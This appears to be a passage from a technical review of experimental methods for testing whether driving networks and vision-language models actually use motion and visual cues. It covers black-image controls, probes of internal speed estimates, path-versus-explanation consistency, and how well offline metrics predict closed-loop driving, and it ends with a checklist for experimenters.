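If text can override the picture, a model might also answer without seeing it. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* with DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions about driving scenes. They gave 12 VLMs normal images, all-black images, and images with 15 kinds of damage, such as fog, blur and transmission errors.

Some of the multiple-choice questions ask how an object in the picture is moving. With three options, guessing gives about 33%.

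| Model | Normal image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion parameters) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-VL (7 billion parameters) | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (72 billion parameters) | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

People scored 93.3% with normal images. Four of the seven models did about as well with a black image as with a normal one, so their scores don't show that they used the image. The other three scored at least 20 points lower with the black image.

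A model can answer without seeing anything partly because of how the questions are worded. A question identifies the object by the camera that recorded it and its position in the image, and Xie and colleagues found that models can guess the object's movement from these details. Models can also default to the most common answer. In the dataset that DriveBench draws on, "going straight" is correct for 78.6% of questions about the camera car's next movement. The team rebalanced the answers, but LLaVA-1.5 still answered "going ahead" whatever kind of damage the image had.

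Black images also made little difference to several models on questions about the car's own future steering and speed. This is weaker evidence, because most of these models scored close to the 25% guessing level even with normal images and their accuracy could not fall much further.

Mentioning the damage in the question lowered LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy by about 20 points on average and led some models to reply that the image didn't allow an answer. They could apparently detect that something was wrong with the image but rarely took it into account unless the question mentioned it.

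DriveBench can't show whether a model uses motion, because each question comes with images from a single moment and the team removed questions that depended heavily on earlier frames. But it does show that a model may answer a question about movement correctly without using the images. A test of motion therefore needs a control with black images as well as one with shuffled frames.

### The speed inside the model and the speed it states

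A model may detect the speed and still answer wrongly. Winter and colleagues trained probes to estimate speed in km/h from the last-layer activations of Cosmos-Reason1, InternVL2.5 and Qwen3-VL.

| Speed to estimate | Probe's average error | Stated answer's average error |
|---|---|---|
| Camera car now | 4.7 to 5.8 km/h | 10.2 to 16.8 km/h |
| Camera car in three seconds | 7.0 to 8.3 km/h | 10.6 to 14.3 km/h |

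The comparison favours the probes, which were trained on 6,000 nuScenes samples with the correct speeds, while the models answered without examples. A probe could learn which speeds are typical of nuScenes, but that alone doesn't explain the gap, because always answering with the median current speed gives an error of 10.5 km/h. The probes also ranked the clips from slow to fast much better than the models' answers did, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.87 against 0.30 to 0.58, and ranking doesn't depend on getting the scale right.

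Some information about speed is also lost between the models' internal activity and their answers when the question states the speed. When six models were given one frame and the correct speed, probes of their internal activity identified the speed class with scores of 95% to 97%, while the models' answers scored between 37% and 79%.

Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL to give speeds in km/h cut the error of its answers on current speed from 10.4 to 2.9 km/h, about the same as the probe's 3.0. The fine-tuned model still answered with only 44 different whole numbers, and 82% of its answers above zero were even, although a probe on the same internal activity gave a smooth range of speeds.

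The fine-tuned model's error on future speed was 6.7 km/h, which it could have achieved without predicting any change in speed. The "same speed as now" rule has an error of 4.1 km/h, so a model that estimated the current speed with an error of 2.9 km/h and repeated that estimate would be wrong about the future speed by at most the sum of the two, about 7 km/h, on average. The improvement is therefore compatible with the copycat shortcut, which would also explain why shuffling made so little difference.

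For the other vehicle, the probes did little better than the answers. Five-frame probe scores ranged from 29% to 50%, so the models seem to hold little information about that vehicle's speed that a probe can read. Oddly, the probes read the other vehicle's speed from the activity better when the question was about the camera car (a median of 52.5%) than when it was about the other vehicle (39.2%). The team suggests that motion across the whole scene provides a reference for both speeds. Vehicles in the same traffic also tend to move at similar speeds, so a probe could score above chance on one vehicle's speed by reading the other's.

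*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* calls a failure perceptual when a probe can't find the information in the model's activity, and cognitive when the probe finds it but the model still answers wrongly. By these definitions, failures on the other vehicle's speed are mostly perceptual, and failures on the car's own speed are largely cognitive.

In that paper, Theodoridis and colleagues used CARLA to make sets of images that differ in only one property, such as whether a pedestrian is present or whether the pedestrian faces left or right, at distances of 5 to 50 metres. They trained probes on every layer of five small VLMs, one of them in two versions. The probes detected the presence of an object well from the middle of the vision part onwards. They could not detect which way a pedestrian or bicycle was facing from the activity averaged over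 the whole image. When the researchers averaged the left and right halves separately, the probes sometimes succeeded, especially at short distances. In those cases, the direction was encoded in the spatial arrangement of the activity, not as a separate signal.

The question that goes with those images is "In which direction is the pedestrian walking?" Each image is a single frame, so the models must infer the direction from the pedestrian's pose, which they represent poorly. Seeing the pedestrian move would help them.

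The same simulator could produce matched clips for the speed test. An experimenter could record one approach at 10 km/h and another at 40 km/h, both ending at the same spot, with motion blur switched off. The last frames would then be identical, so scenery could not reveal the speed. In nuScenes, scenery can reveal speed, since a red light ahead suggests a different speed than a wide empty road does. This is probably why single-frame probes for current speed scored 56% to 62%.

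### A model trained to drive

Alpamayo-1.5 has already had training for driving, which might have taught it to use motion. Winter and colleagues compared it with Qwen3-VL, using five frames and no speed hint:

| Speed to estimate | Qwen3-VL, probe | Qwen3-VL, answers | Alpamayo-1.5, probe | Alpamayo-1.5, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other vehicle | 41.1% | 30.5% | 60.7% | 29.7% |
| Camera car now | 77.3% | 40.9% | 74.4% | 44.3% |
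| Camera car in three seconds | 61.8% or 66.5% | 51.4% | 69.0% | 32.9% |

The clearest difference is in the probe for the other vehicle. Training for driving may have taught Alpamayo-1.5 to represent how fast other cars move, which a planner needs but a general VLM rarely does. But its training included data derived from nuScenes, so it may already have seen these recordings. Despite the difference in the probe, its answers about the other vehicle were no better than Qwen3-VL's.

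The team tested only the part of Alpamayo-1.5 that produces text, so the result doesn't show whether the model uses speed when it drives. The part that plans the path receives the model's internal activity directly and could use speed information that is missing from the model's answers about driving.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked ten driving models and three general VLMs questions such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red, and separately measured the error of the models' planned paths. The correlation between path error and correct answers was only −0.1, so a model's answers are a poor guide to its paths. Alpamayo-1.5 had the fourth-lowest path error, at 1.31 metres, but answered only 36.9% of the questions correctly, less than the 45.8% expected from guessing.

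Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Chembu and colleagues also counted unreadable answers as wrong, which may have lowered Alpamayo-1.5's score in particular. Winter and colleagues had to give it lettered options because it did not reliably follow their usual answer format.

Manalu and colleagues checked whether a model's planned path matched the written reason in the same output. They used scenes where the reason described a move to the left or right, and checked which side the path ended on. AutoVLA's path matched its written reason in 66 of 74 scenes (89%) from NVIDIA's recordings, while Alpamayo-1.5's matched in 71 of 155 (46%). The endpoints of Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths differed by a median of only 1 centimetre.

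Some of these mismatches may not be real contradictions. If the car nudges left around a stopped truck on a road that bends right, its path can still end to the right of where it started. Measuring the endpoint from the centre of the lane would remove this effect. But even with bends, "left" paths should on average end further left than "right" paths, unless the nudges are very small.

### Tests on planned paths

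An experimenter has to measure the path to find out whether motion in the images affects the driving. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured it for Impromptu-VLA, a model with 3 billion parameters. The model receives one front-camera image and text giving the car's current state and its motion over the past three seconds. They altered the image and left the text unchanged, first in open loop on nuScenes and then in closed loop in NeuroNCAP, a simulator of dangerous situations.

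| Change to the image | Path error, open loop | Safety score, closed loop | Scenarios with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.311 m | 1.555 | 76.6% |
| Replaced with random noise | 0.323 m | 1.471 | 73.7% |
| Removed | 0.333 m | 1.328 | 79.3% |
| Detail reduced by 90% | 0.319 m | 1.066 | 85.0% |
| Large blocks of image features rearranged | 0.325 m | 1.680 | 73.1% |

Removing the image raised the open-loop error by only 7.1% but lowered the closed-loop safety score by 14.6%. In one scenario with a stationary car in the way, the model braked with the image but drove on without it. The image therefore mattered more when something unexpected lay ahead.

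The closed-loop scores are hard to interpret, though. The model crashed in about three quarters of the scenarios even with a perfect image, so it had little room to get worse. A coarse image did more harm than no image, and rearranging the blocks improved the score by 8.0%. He and colleagues suggest that the rearranged scene looked more complicated and made the model more cautious. Because destroying the scene's layout can raise the score by 8%, a fall of 14.6% is only modest evidence that the image helped.

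This model also can't use image motion, because it receives only one frame at a time. Its only information about movement comes from the text. Removing the image tests whether the model uses the scene, but testing whether a model uses motion requires one that receives several frames.

Cercola and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they gave VaVAM a single repeated frame. The model's paths became shorter, which is more direct evidence than any of the answers about speed that a current model's path depends on changes between frames. The result doesn't show whether the order of the frames matters.

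The shuffle test could settle that question for Alpamayo-1.5. An experimenter would shuffle the older frames and measure how far the planned path moved, first with the numerical record of past motion and then without it. If the model relies on the record when it is available but can otherwise use the images, shuffling would change the path only when the record was missing. Removing the record also makes the input unusual, but it would be missing from both the ordered and the shuffled version, so the difference between their paths would still measure the effect of frame order.

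## When does an altered input mislead the experimenter?

Reversed and shuffled clips were out of distribution for the Berkeley network. A change in its output could mean that the network had lost a cue it was using, or only that it was responding arbitrarily to unfamiliar input.

### Confusion or cue use

Researchers who study image classifiers face the same problem. Sara Hooker and colleagues pointed out that when blanking out part of a picture lowers a network's accuracy, the cause could be the missing information or the odd look of the blanks. They therefore blanked out the same parts of the training pictures, trained a new network on them, and measured its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on pictures with blanks, a loss of accuracy should come from the missing information.

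As with Zhou and colleagues' training on shuffled frames, though, the result is evidence about the task and not about the original network. If the original network steers only by the left lane line, a new network trained with that line blanked out would probably learn to use the right line and steer just as well.

In 2021, Peter Hase and colleagues proposed training a single text classifier on texts with some words removed, so that it is used to gaps before the test. Li, Chan and Chen similarly removed random road users from their training clips. This method suits tests that remove words or image regions better than tests of frame order, because a shuffled training clip still needs a steering value. If the experimenter keeps the original value, the network learns to ignore order, and the training removes the dependence that the experimenter wanted to measure.

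Even without retraining the network, the experimenter can look at how its steering changes. A network confused by the altered input could easily steer at zero or scatter in both directions, but it is unlikely to swap left and right turns. If steering on 20 reversed clips went left or right at random, all 20 would reverse about once in a million experiments. Clips from the same drive resemble each other, so the true odds are less extreme. Even so, the reversal that the Berkeley team found is better evidence of cue use than steering that falls to zero, because zero may be the network's default.

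Changing the input in small steps also helps, because a clip played 10% faster is still close to the training footage. If steering changes slightly at 10%, more at 20% and more again at 50%, the network is probably responding to the same property throughout. A sudden jump would suggest that the input had become too different from that footage.

### Driving at an unfamiliar speed

A faster drive can itself be unfamiliar to a driving network, as researchers at the University of Tartu showed with a one-tenth-scale car in *Combating the effects of speed and delays in end-to-end self-driving*. Faster playback may therefore also give the network unfamiliar input, though it seems safer than shuffling because it resembles a faster drive.

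They first trained a "teacher" network to drive round a 17-metre indoor track at various speeds. The teacher then recorded about 20,000 frames at roughly 24 seconds a lap and a similar number at roughly 15 seconds a lap. Using a network as the driver avoided the jerky steering that people produced at high speed. The researchers then trained networks on either the slow or the fast recordings. Each network steered using only the latest frame or the last three, while a person controlled the throttle. They tested every network at both speeds.

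| Network | Training speed | Test speed | Average steering error on recordings | Collisions on the track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single frame | Slow | Slow | 0.0232 | 0 |
| Single frame | Slow | Fast | 0.0473 | 10 |
| Single frame | Fast | Fast | 0.0237 | 2 |
| Single frame | Fast | Slow | 0.0266 | 16 |
| Three frames | Slow | Slow | 0.0888 | 0 |
| Three frames | Slow | Fast | 0.1298 | 20 |
| Three frames | Fast | Fast | 0.0612 | 8 |
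| Three frames | Fast | Slow | 0.0614 | 19 |

The paper gives the collisions as totals for ten laps, but the master's thesis behind this part of the work, Roosild's *Driving Speed as a Hidden Factor Behind Distribution Shift* (2022), counts them over two trials of ten laps each.

Every network drove worse at the unfamiliar speed. Those trained on slow driving turned too late and hit the outside wall, and those trained on fast driving turned too early and hit the inside wall. The correct steering had changed, because a fast car slips more and travels further before its wheels respond, so it has to start turning earlier and turn more sharply. Unfamiliar input can't explain the single-frame networks' errors, since one frame looks almost the same at either speed.

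In the Berkeley playback test, the network may have steered more sharply on faster clips partly because it had learned a real connection between speed and steering. In the Tartu recordings, the same teacher steered more sharply when it drove faster, and the Berkeley drivers may have done so too. The network's sharper steering had looked like a mistake because, by geometry alone, a bend needs the same steering at any speed.

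For the three-frame networks, driving faster also changed the input, because the picture moves further between frames. To measure how unfamiliar this input was, the researchers took the 256 activations in the layer before the output and calculated their average distance to the five nearest sets of activations from the training data. On new recordings at the speed a network was trained on, the distance averaged 0.81. On recordings at the other speed, it averaged 1.82 for networks trained on slow driving and 1.21 for networks trained on fast driving.

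The best version of this measure placed the unfamiliar example further away than the familiar one 91% of the time for the slow-trained networks and 83% for the fast-trained ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

Real fast recordings also contain a little more motion blur. To remove this difference, the researchers made artificial fast clips by skipping every other frame of the slow recordings, which left the individual frames unchanged. The activations still differed, so larger jumps between frames were enough to make the input unfamiliar.

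In Roosild's analysis of the artificial clips, a different distance measure averaged 17 at the familiar speed and 66 at the unfamiliar one, and it separated clips at the two speeds almost perfectly. The average steering error, though, rose only from 0.071 to 0.077. A large distance therefore shows that an input is unfamiliar, but not that the network's response to it is arbitrary.

An experimenter could apply the same measure to reversed and shuffled clips. If reversed clips were no further from the training data than ordinary new clips, it would be hard to dismiss the reversed steering as confusion. If they were much further away, confusion would remain a possible explanation, and the experimenter would have to use the pattern of the response to decide.

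### What the editing adds

The Berkeley team's slow clips contained interpolated pictures, and their fast clips did not.

Interpolated frames tend to be smoother than recorded ones. Averaging two frames halves the variance of random camera noise and blurs edges that don't line up. Both effects reduce temporal variance, which the team proposed as the cue for throttle. Interpolation could therefore explain part of the lower throttle on slow clips, but not the higher throttle on fast clips.

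A control clip could measure the effect of interpolation. If the recorded frames are at times 0, 1, 2 and so on, a half-speed clip uses times 0, 0.5, 1, up to 4.5. The control would use times 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, up to 9.5, so every frame would be interpolated but the car would move at its normal speed. If throttle also fell on this clip, interpolation would be at least partly responsible for the drop on the half-speed clip.

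A faster camera would avoid the problem. The experimenter could record at 60 frames a second and play back at 30, using every second frame for normal speed, every frame for half speed and every fourth frame for double speed. All three versions would consist of real pictures with the same exposure time.

### Choosing clips the network predicts well

The Berkeley team kept only clips for which the network already predicted the driving well. This would be a serious problem in an experiment that measured errors. Suppose a network's steering errors are spread evenly between 0 and 0.10 because of incidental details unrelated to the cue. If the experimenter keeps only the clips with errors below 0.02, their average error is about 0.01. Any edit that changes those details could bring the average back to about 0.05, so even a harmless edit would seem to make the average error five times larger.

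The team avoided this by comparing the network's outputs on altered clips with its outputs on normal ones, not with the human driver's commands. But incidental variation also flattens a fitted line. If the steering a scene calls for has a standard deviation of 0.2 across clips, and incidental details add independent variation of 0.1 to each prediction, an edit with no real effect gives a slope of

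*0.2² / (0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.8*

instead of 1. An experimenter could mistake this for weaker steering. Some of the flattening that the Berkeley team saw for slow video could have arisen this way, although keeping well-predicted clips limits it by excluding large incidental variations. The steeper line for fast video can't have this cause.

A clip at normal speed that starts one frame later provides a baseline, because its slope should be close to 1. The experimenter can avoid the selection problem by choosing clips by how the human drove, without looking at the network's predictions. Results for poorly predicted clips are worth reporting separately, since those clips may include the situations where the network relies on a different cue.

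### Cues that replace each other

Suppose a network brakes for a van according to whichever signal is stronger, the van's growth in the picture or its stereo disparity. Its braking might look like this:

| | Disparity present | Disparity removed |
|---|---|---|
| Growth present | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Growth removed | 0.8 | 0 |

If a network can drive using either of two cues, an experimenter who removed one at a time would see no change and wrongly conclude that the network used neither. Only removing both cues would reveal the dependence. The Berkeley stereo result has this weakness because every version of the clips still contained motion.

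Testing every combination of three cues takes 8 versions of each clip, and ten cues take 1,024. A method that needs fewer tests is to make two cues conflict. If growth suggests that the van is 10 metres away, disparity suggests 20 metres, and the network brakes as it normally would at 12 metres, then growth has about four times as much influence as disparity. Van Dijk and de Croon did this by changing a car's size and its position in the picture separately. Small conflicts are best, because large ones produce scenes that could not exist.

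Training recordings can also make a cue redundant. *Combating the effects of speed and delays in end-to-end self-driving* gives the example of training data in which the car always drives at 50 km/h on straights and 25 km/h in turns. The shape of the road then reveals the speed, so a multi-frame network doesn't need to learn to measure it from motion. If changing the playback speed didn't affect this network's output, networks of the same design might still be able to use motion. A fairer test would train the network on recordings of the same roads at several speeds.

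The place of training matters for the same reason. Hornauer and Yellapragada's talk slides compare networks trained on forest trails, on sidewalks or on both. This comparison is most useful if the experimenter tests every network on both kinds of clip. If a forest-trained network stopped responding to frame order on sidewalk clips, the straight edges of the sidewalk might have replaced motion as its cue, or the network might handle unfamiliar scenery badly. Testing the network trained on both would help to distinguish these explanations, because neither kind of scene is new to it. All three networks would need the same amount of training data, because otherwise differences between them could be due to the amount of data rather than the place of training.

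### One network and no intervals

The Berkeley team published no slopes or intervals. Clips from the same drive share scenery, light and driver, so an interval has to account for their similarity. If 200 clips come from five drives, the experimenter should resample whole drives, because resampling single clips would make the result look far too precise.

That interval would still describe only one trained network. If that network had a slope of 1.3 and four other copies, trained from different starting values, had slopes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, testing the first copy on more clips would not reveal the spread. The Tartu researchers trained five copies of each network for their tests on recordings but drove only one copy of each on the track. Some of the differences in collisions may therefore come from variation between individual copies.

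Different designs can vary even more. Teti, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures in an Autonomous Vehicle*, trained seven designs to drive a small vehicle round an indoor track. Each design learned from single greyscale frames, single colour frames, or stacks of the current greyscale frame and the ones 5 and 15 frames earlier.

Most designs drove very well with at least one kind of input, but results varied considerably between designs and inputs. AlexNet with single colour frames did best overall, succeeding on every attempt in familiar conditions but on only 55% of attempts after the researchers changed the surroundings and put new objects on the track. Networks with similar success rates did not necessarily follow similar paths, so equal driving performance doesn't show that two networks use the same cues.

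### Do results on recordings predict driving?

Most of the experiments on cues are open-loop, so they don't show whether the car would drive differently. There is more evidence on the related question of whether a network's errors on recordings predict how well it drives.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer in the CARLA simulator, testing each at several stages of training. They compared the networks' steering errors on recordings with the share of 25 trips that they completed. The networks only steered, while a program with full knowledge of the scene controlled the speed. These are the correlations for the half with the lowest errors, ignoring the sign:

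| Measure of error | Recordings | Correlation with completed trips |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Front camera | 0.39 |
| Squared error | Front camera, with disturbances to the steering | 0.54 |
| Squared error | Front and side cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute error | Front camera | 0.61 |
| Wrong choice of left, straight or right | Front camera | 0.65 |
| Error above a set fraction of the correct steering | Front camera | 0.64 |

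The side cameras and the disturbances probably helped because they show the view from a car that is off course. A network that drives will drift and have to correct itself, and recordings of good driving hardly test that ability. This is a reason to include off-centre clips in a cue experiment.

Two of the networks had similar average errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The one that crashed made a large, brief error in a turn, which is not apparent in an average over the whole recording. The timing of errors also matters. At 10 metres per second, a car heading 1 degree to the right of its lane drifts 0.87 metres in five seconds. If the error alternates between left and right, its average size is the same but the car stays in its lane. Surprisingly, adding up errors over successive moments did not improve the correlation.

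With only 25 trips, some differences between networks are also uncertain. A network that completes 20 of them has an observed success rate of 80%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 91%.

Recent studies found equally weak or weaker correlations for the usual measures. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tested 82 versions of the TransFuser network on longer and more complex CARLA routes, using a driving score that combines distance completed with penalties for collisions and other violations. The two measures with correlations of 0.65 and 0.64 in 2018 reached only 0.22 and 0.56.

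Aich and colleagues improved on this by giving more weight to errors made when the network was unsure. To estimate this uncertainty, they ran the network several times with random units switched off and measured how much its output varied. The weighted measure had a correlation of 0.69, or 0.80 when they estimated uncertainty from several networks instead. However, they also tuned how the measure combined different kinds of error, and the 82 versions had closely related designs, so the measure may do less well on other planners. In a small test with a model car among pedestrians, a simpler error measure predicted the driving score better.

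*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for planners of different designs. If a smaller distance from the human driver's path meant better driving, the correlation between that distance and driving quality would be close to −1. The paper reports −0.36 for seven planners, although the values in its table give about −0.14. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero with so few planners.

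A score from the NAVSIM benchmark correlated much better with closed-loop driving, at 0.90 across eight planners. With so few planners, the true value could still be as low as about 0.5. The score is based on whether the planned path would hit something, leave the road or make too little progress. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.45 for collision avoidance, partly because every planner scored at least 97.8% on avoiding collisions. SafeDrive had the third-best NAVSIM score but the fifth-best driving score, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly.

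Very large errors are still informative. In the *DriveE2E* (2025) benchmark, the planner with the largest error on recordings also drove worst, but the one with the smallest error did not drive best.

Delay is another reason for the disagreement. A network's score on recordings is the same whether it takes a hundredth of a second to compute its answer or a full second, but a moving car has travelled further by the time it acts. In a separate experiment, the Tartu researchers trained single-frame networks on a person driving laps in about 8.3 seconds, or about 2 metres per second. The network took 24 milliseconds to compute a command, and the researchers added pauses of up to 100 milliseconds. They also trained versions to predict the steering that the person applied a little after each picture. For every combination, they looked for the fastest safe lap:

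| Total computing delay | Steering at the time of the picture | Steering 50 ms later | Steering 100 ms later | Steering 150 ms later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 ms | 8.5 s | 7.4 s | No safe lap | No safe lap |
| 49 ms | 8.6 s | 7.8 s | 8.0 s | No safe lap |
| 74 ms | 10.1 s | 9.1 s | 8.5 s | No safe lap |
| 99 ms | 11.5 s | 10.5 s | 9.4 s | 8.1 s |
| 124 ms | 12.5 s | 11.3 s | 10.6 s | 9.1 s |

At 2 metres per second, a car with a 74-millisecond delay moves 15 centimetres before it responds, on a track 60 to 80 centimetres wide. Predicting further ahead compensated for longer delays but made the car turn too early when the delay was short. The pauses also reduced the number of decisions per second, so the delay may not account for the whole effect. If a network predicts several future commands, as the Berkeley one did, the experimenter should measure the command the car would actually use.

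*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that closed-loop results also depend on the simulator's physics and on the controller that turns a planned path into steering and throttle. It recommends combining at least one test on real recordings with one in which other road users react. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) questions whether a check of passenger comfort still measures what its designers intended when moved to a closed-loop benchmark. For example, a car that never moves has no acceleration or jerk, so it could appear perfectly comfortable.

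These comparisons concern errors and driving quality, so they don't show whether a network that responds strongly to frame order on recordings also depends on it when driving. To find out, an experimenter could let a network drive in a simulator while a program continuously alters its camera images, for instance by shuffling the older frames. Doing this with 20 networks would show whether those that respond most on recordings also change their driving most when their images are altered. In a test of Impromptu-VLA by He and colleagues, removing the image mattered more in the simulator than on recordings, which suggests that the two responses can differ.

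### A checklist for experimenters

1. Before the test, write down how the output should change if the network uses the cue and how it should change if the network uses the most plausible alternative.
2. Change the cue in several steps, starting close to its natural value.
3. Put an unaltered version through the same editing software, so that it has the same artefacts.
4. Compare the network's activations on altered clips and on ordinary new clips with those on the training data.
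5. Choose clips without looking at the network's predictions, and say how many were left out and why.
6. Include situations in which the cue should matter, such as an obstacle ahead or a car that is off-centre.
7. Remove cues together as well as separately, and make them disagree by small amounts.
8. Publish the slopes, the scatter around each line, and intervals based on whole drives.
9. Train at least five copies from different starting values. For a claim about networks in general, add other designs and training locations.
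10. Repeat the change in closed loop, at speeds found in the training data and with a realistic computing delay.
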